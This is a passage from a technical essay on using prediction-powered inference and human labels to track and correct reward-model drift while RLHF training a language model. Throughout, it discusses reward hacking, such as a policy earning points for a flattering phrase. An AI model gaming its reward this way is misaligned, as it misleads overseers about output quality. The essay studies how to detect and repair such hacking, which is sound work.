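labels per checkpoint.

| Correlation | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 204 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 364 |
| 0.2 | 384 |
| 0 | 400 |

If the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the number of human labels needed nearly doubles, but it can't exceed 400 as long as the variance of the ratings stays the same. Estimating the weight from the same labels raises this limit by only about one label.

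The table also shows that a remedy can save only a limited number of labels. Raising the correlation back from 0.2 to 0.5 saves 84 labels per checkpoint, or 1,680 over 20 checkpoints. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so training a replacement from scratch could take more labels than it saves. In that case, it would be worth doing only if it produced a better policy.

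### Refitting the reward model without new labels

The refitting method that Ackermann and colleagues use against covariate shift needs no new human labels. It weights each of the original comparisons by how much more probable the pair has become:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

In theory, this gives the reward model that fits the current policy best if data is unlimited, but with limited data a few pairs can dominate the fit. The researchers' bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

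The summarization result reported earlier came from a 1-billion-parameter policy, but the method also helped other policies. It raised the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task and from 66.1% to 69.5% on short chatbot requests. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes, or about 19%.

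It is less clear that the reweighting caused these gains. To keep the weights stable in the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them so much that, by their formula, no pair's weight could exceed about 1.002, and a pair that had become $10^{20}$ times less probable would still have a weight of about 0.96. Their ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, which would show how much such small differences matter. In single runs at different degrees of flattening, the win rate went from 74.3% to 70.0% and back to 74.3%, which looks more like noise than a trend.

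Another approach is to sample new outputs from the current policy and label them automatically. Ackermann and colleagues tested one such method, which treats the answer the policy gives most consistently as the better one. On summarization, it did worse than leaving the reward model unchanged, with win rates of 57.1% instead of 62.9% for the smaller model and 72.8% instead of 80.5% for Qwen.

Huang, Xia and colleagues had more success in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) by giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a text. At each training step, they take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt, treat them as preferred and rejected, and update a small part of the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat models, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate of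 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 28.4% to 34.5%. On summarization, it raised a smaller model's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%.

The hidden states seem to matter, since updating only the reward model's scoring layer without them lowered the summarization win rate to 66.9%. But the preferences still come from the reward model's own ranking. If it ranks an answer first because of a flattering phrase, the update treats that answer as better and may reinforce the error. Huang and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but they measured it on a fixed set of comparisons. Neither group measured how well the updated scores correlate with human ratings of the current policy's outputs, so they haven't shown that refitting restores the saving in human labels.

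### Recalibrating the score

A cheaper remedy leaves the reward model as it is and learns a better conversion from scores to ratings. Ordinary PPI uses a straight line. *Predictions as Surrogates* replaces it with a flexible function that predicts the average human label at each score. The label saving then becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid s]\big)}{\sigma_g^2},$$

which is never smaller than the squared correlation, and equals it when the relation is a straight line.

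Suppose a judge gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and people give those outputs average ratings of 3, 5 and 5. A straight line fitted to these points captures three-quarters of the variance in ratings that the scores could explain, and recalibration recovers the rest. On real data, the method needed 24% to 26% fewer labels than PPI++ in a study of income and age, 16% to 20% fewer in one of wine ratings, and 5% to 7% fewer in one of politeness. All three studies estimated regression coefficients, so the reduction in labels could be smaller when estimating a checkpoint's mean rating.

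Recalibration can't recover information that the scores no longer contain. In the earlier example of a reward model that measures only length, the correlation is zero when the average answer has the ideal length. The scores still carry some information, because answers that are much too short or much too long are worse, but even a perfect recalibration curve would save less than 2% of the labels.

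Adding another feature can help much more. When the flattering phrase appeared in 48% of outputs, the label saving had fallen to 11%. If the team finds the phrase by reading outputs, it can search all 10,000 outputs for the phrase and fit the ratings to both the score and whether the phrase appears. In that example, this restores the full 36% saving, so 200 labels are again worth 313 instead of 225. But the policy still gets three points for using the phrase unless the team also changes the reward.

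### Why labels shouldn't both refit and correct a score

PPI uses the errors on labeled outputs to estimate the errors on unlabeled ones. If the team has fitted the score to those same labels, the errors on them will be unusually small. In the extreme case, the refitted model memorizes all 200 ratings and the measured errors are zero. PPI then makes no correction and reports almost no uncertainty, however wrong the scores are for the other 9,800 outputs.

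Milder overfitting also makes the confidence interval too narrow. Suppose the team fits a linear regression with 50 features to 200 labels and uses the same labels for the correction. With normally distributed data, the measured residual variance is about 25% too low, while the actual variance of the estimate is about a third larger than it would be if the coefficients were known. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about 86% of the time.

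Cross-fitting, the split into halves that removed the bias from tuning the weight, also solves this problem. Every label helps fit one version of the score and correct the other. *Predictions as Surrogates* uses three parts, which rotate through three roles: making a rough first estimate, fitting the conversion, and tuning the weight and making the correction. For large samples, the result is never less precise than human labels alone, even if the fitted conversion is poor.

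Splitting the labels can't make a fit with too many features useful. With only 100 labels in each half, the variance of the prediction errors on new outputs would be about twice the residual variance for a fit with 50 features, but only about 6% above it for a fit with five. The team could also refit on labels from earlier checkpoints without causing bias, and save all the current labels for the correction.

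### Adding a scorer the policy hasn't trained against

A second reward model, or a language model that acts as a judge, may still recognize differences in quality that the first one misses. If the two scores have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the ratings and $c$ with each other, the best combination saves

$$\frac{\rho_1^2+\rho_2^2-2\rho_1\rho_2c}{1-c^2}$$

of the labels. When each has a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings, one score alone saves 25%. Together they save 42% if $c=0.2$, but only 28% if $c=0.8$. A second scorer is therefore most useful if it makes different mistakes, and reward models trained on the same comparisons often make the same ones.

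A scorer can be unreliable even if the policy never trained on it. The smaller reward model in OpenAI's summarization experiments lost accuracy on the optimized policy's outputs, though it wasn't used to train that policy. The new scorer also has to stay out of training. A team that uses it to choose among many checkpoints is already optimizing against it, though only weakly.

A team may not be able to afford to run every scorer on every output. In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) start with a set of outputs that have human labels and scores from every scorer. They estimate how the labels and scores vary together, then calculate how many more outputs each combination of scorers should evaluate and how much weight each score should get. In one test, they used 250 human labels and two versions of Gemini as judges to estimate how often people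 preferred one chat model to another. Their method had a lower error than every alternative at every budget.

The more expensive Gemini judge correlated no better with human preferences than the cheaper one, so using it alone was never the best choice. In a second test, on mathematical proofs, giving a judge more time to reason made it more accurate but did not generally reduce its bias. A team should therefore measure a new scorer's correlation with human labels on a few dozen outputs from the current policy before paying for thousands of scores.

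Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated the weights and the mean from the same labels. In a third test, on factual accuracy, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time at large budgets, a shortfall that disappeared with 1,000 labels. None of the tests used a policy trained against one of the scorers, so they don't show how quickly a new scorer would become less useful if training continued.

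### Repairing the reward itself

To change the policy's incentives, the team has to correct the training reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the existing reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy, fit the correction to these preferences, and repeat.

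Many different corrections could explain the same preferences, so the method favors corrections close to zero wherever the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favors lowering the reward of the rejected behavior over raising that of the preferred one. This suits rewards that are too high for a few kinds of bad behavior, as in most known cases of reward hacking. Both biases weaken with more data, so the method can still learn other kinds of correction.

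Comparing the current policy's outputs with an older policy's can also reveal flaws that all the current outputs share. If two current answers end in the same boilerplate paragraph, raters can't show that they dislike it by choosing between them, but they can by preferring an older answer that lacks it.

The researchers tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments described earlier. In all four, it outperformed the reference policy and, by the end, matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and keeping the original reward with a penalty for drift. But the preferences were simulated from the true reward, so they contained none of the systematic errors that people make. None of the environments involved a language model.

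The repair did not always last. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance held up or improved in traffic and pandemic control but eventually got worse in the glucose environment.

### Stopping or restraining training

The team can also stop training and keep an earlier checkpoint, which requires no labels beyond those it already collects. But losing the label saving is a poor reason to stop. In the normal model of best-of-n, a team that stopped at four candidates because the saving had dropped would give up more than half of the improvement available with 100. A falling mean rating or a negative within-prompt covariance is a better reason to stop.

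Choosing the checkpoint with the highest estimated rating introduces a small winner's curse. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 0.085 points, the highest estimate would be about 0.16 points too high on average. New labels for the chosen checkpoint remove this bias.

The team can also penalize drift more strongly, but the best strength depends on the reward model and the task. Ackermann and colleagues found that a KL penalty slightly weaker than their default raised the gold score in ordinary training, though not as much as refitting did. But a very weak penalty gave very poor results for the smallest proxies that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. Without gold labels, the team can't tell which case applies.

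### Does continual correction answer Goodhart's law?

A team that keeps collecting human labels can use them to correct the score, which largely protects its estimate of the average rating from Goodhart's law. If the team retunes the weight at every checkpoint, the PPI estimate stays nearly unbiased however badly the policy exploits the reward model, and it never needs more labels than an estimate from human labels alone would. The estimate is still only as good as the raters, who may be misled. Correcting the score with new labels helps much less with rare failures and with training.

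The ceiling of 400 labels assumes that the variance of ratings stays constant. If a policy begins to alternate between excellent and terrible answers, the variance can grow, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion. The fixed ends of the rating scale limit this growth. Ratings from 1 to 7 have a variance of at most 9, reached when half the outputs get a 1 and half get a 7. In the running case the variance starts at 2.25, so the ceiling could rise at most fourfold, to 1,600. That many labels would be expensive, but the team would see the variance rising in its labels.

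Teams set labeling budgets early, when the reward model looks most useful. Suppose a team plans for 204 labels per checkpoint because the correlation is 0.7, which gives it an 81% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 standard deviations between two checkpoints. Once the correlation has fallen to 0.2 at both, the same budget gives it only a 54% chance. This loss of precision comes late in training, when a decline in quality is most likely. The team can avoid it by reserving enough money for 400 labels at every checkpoint and spending only what it needs. Over 20 checkpoints, that means budgeting for 8,000 labels instead of 4,080.

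Rare, severe failures are harder to detect because they barely affect the mean. If 1% of outputs deserve a 1 instead of the usual 5.2, the mean rating falls by only 0.04 points, far less than the margin of error. Counting failures directly also takes many labels. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 200 random labels is $(1-p)^{200}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 1.5%. So even if 200 labels turn up no failures, there could still be about 150 among 10,000 outputs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels without a failure.

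PPI offers little protection here. If the 200 labels contain no failures, there is no variation for the scores to explain, so the estimated best weight is zero. The estimated failure rate is then also zero, and the usual formula gives it a standard error of zero. The team would do better to use the 1.5% bound.

The team could also label outputs where it expects failures. If a simple test flags 5% of outputs as suspicious, finding no failures in 200 labels from that group would show that failures within it make up less than 0.08% of all outputs. Those labels would not measure failures in the other 95%. Targeted labeling works well for failures the team can anticipate, but an optimized policy may produce ones that neither the team nor its scorers know how to recognize.

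Finally, PPI measures the gap between reward scores and human judgment but does not close it. Its correction is one number for the whole checkpoint. Subtracting 0.4 points from every score, for example, makes the reported average right but leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so the policy has the same incentives as before. The team can still act on the measurement by stopping training or by using the labels to repair the reward.

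A repaired reward may have flaws of its own, and the glucose result shows that it can fail under further optimization. OpenAI's summarization reward model still lost accuracy after training on comparisons from earlier optimized policies. Reusing old comparisons seems to bring diminishing returns. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, the win rate rose from 68.6% after two rounds to 74.4% after four, but only to 74.9% after five. A team that keeps training on repaired rewards therefore needs new human labels after each repair, for outputs from the policy trained on the latest reward.
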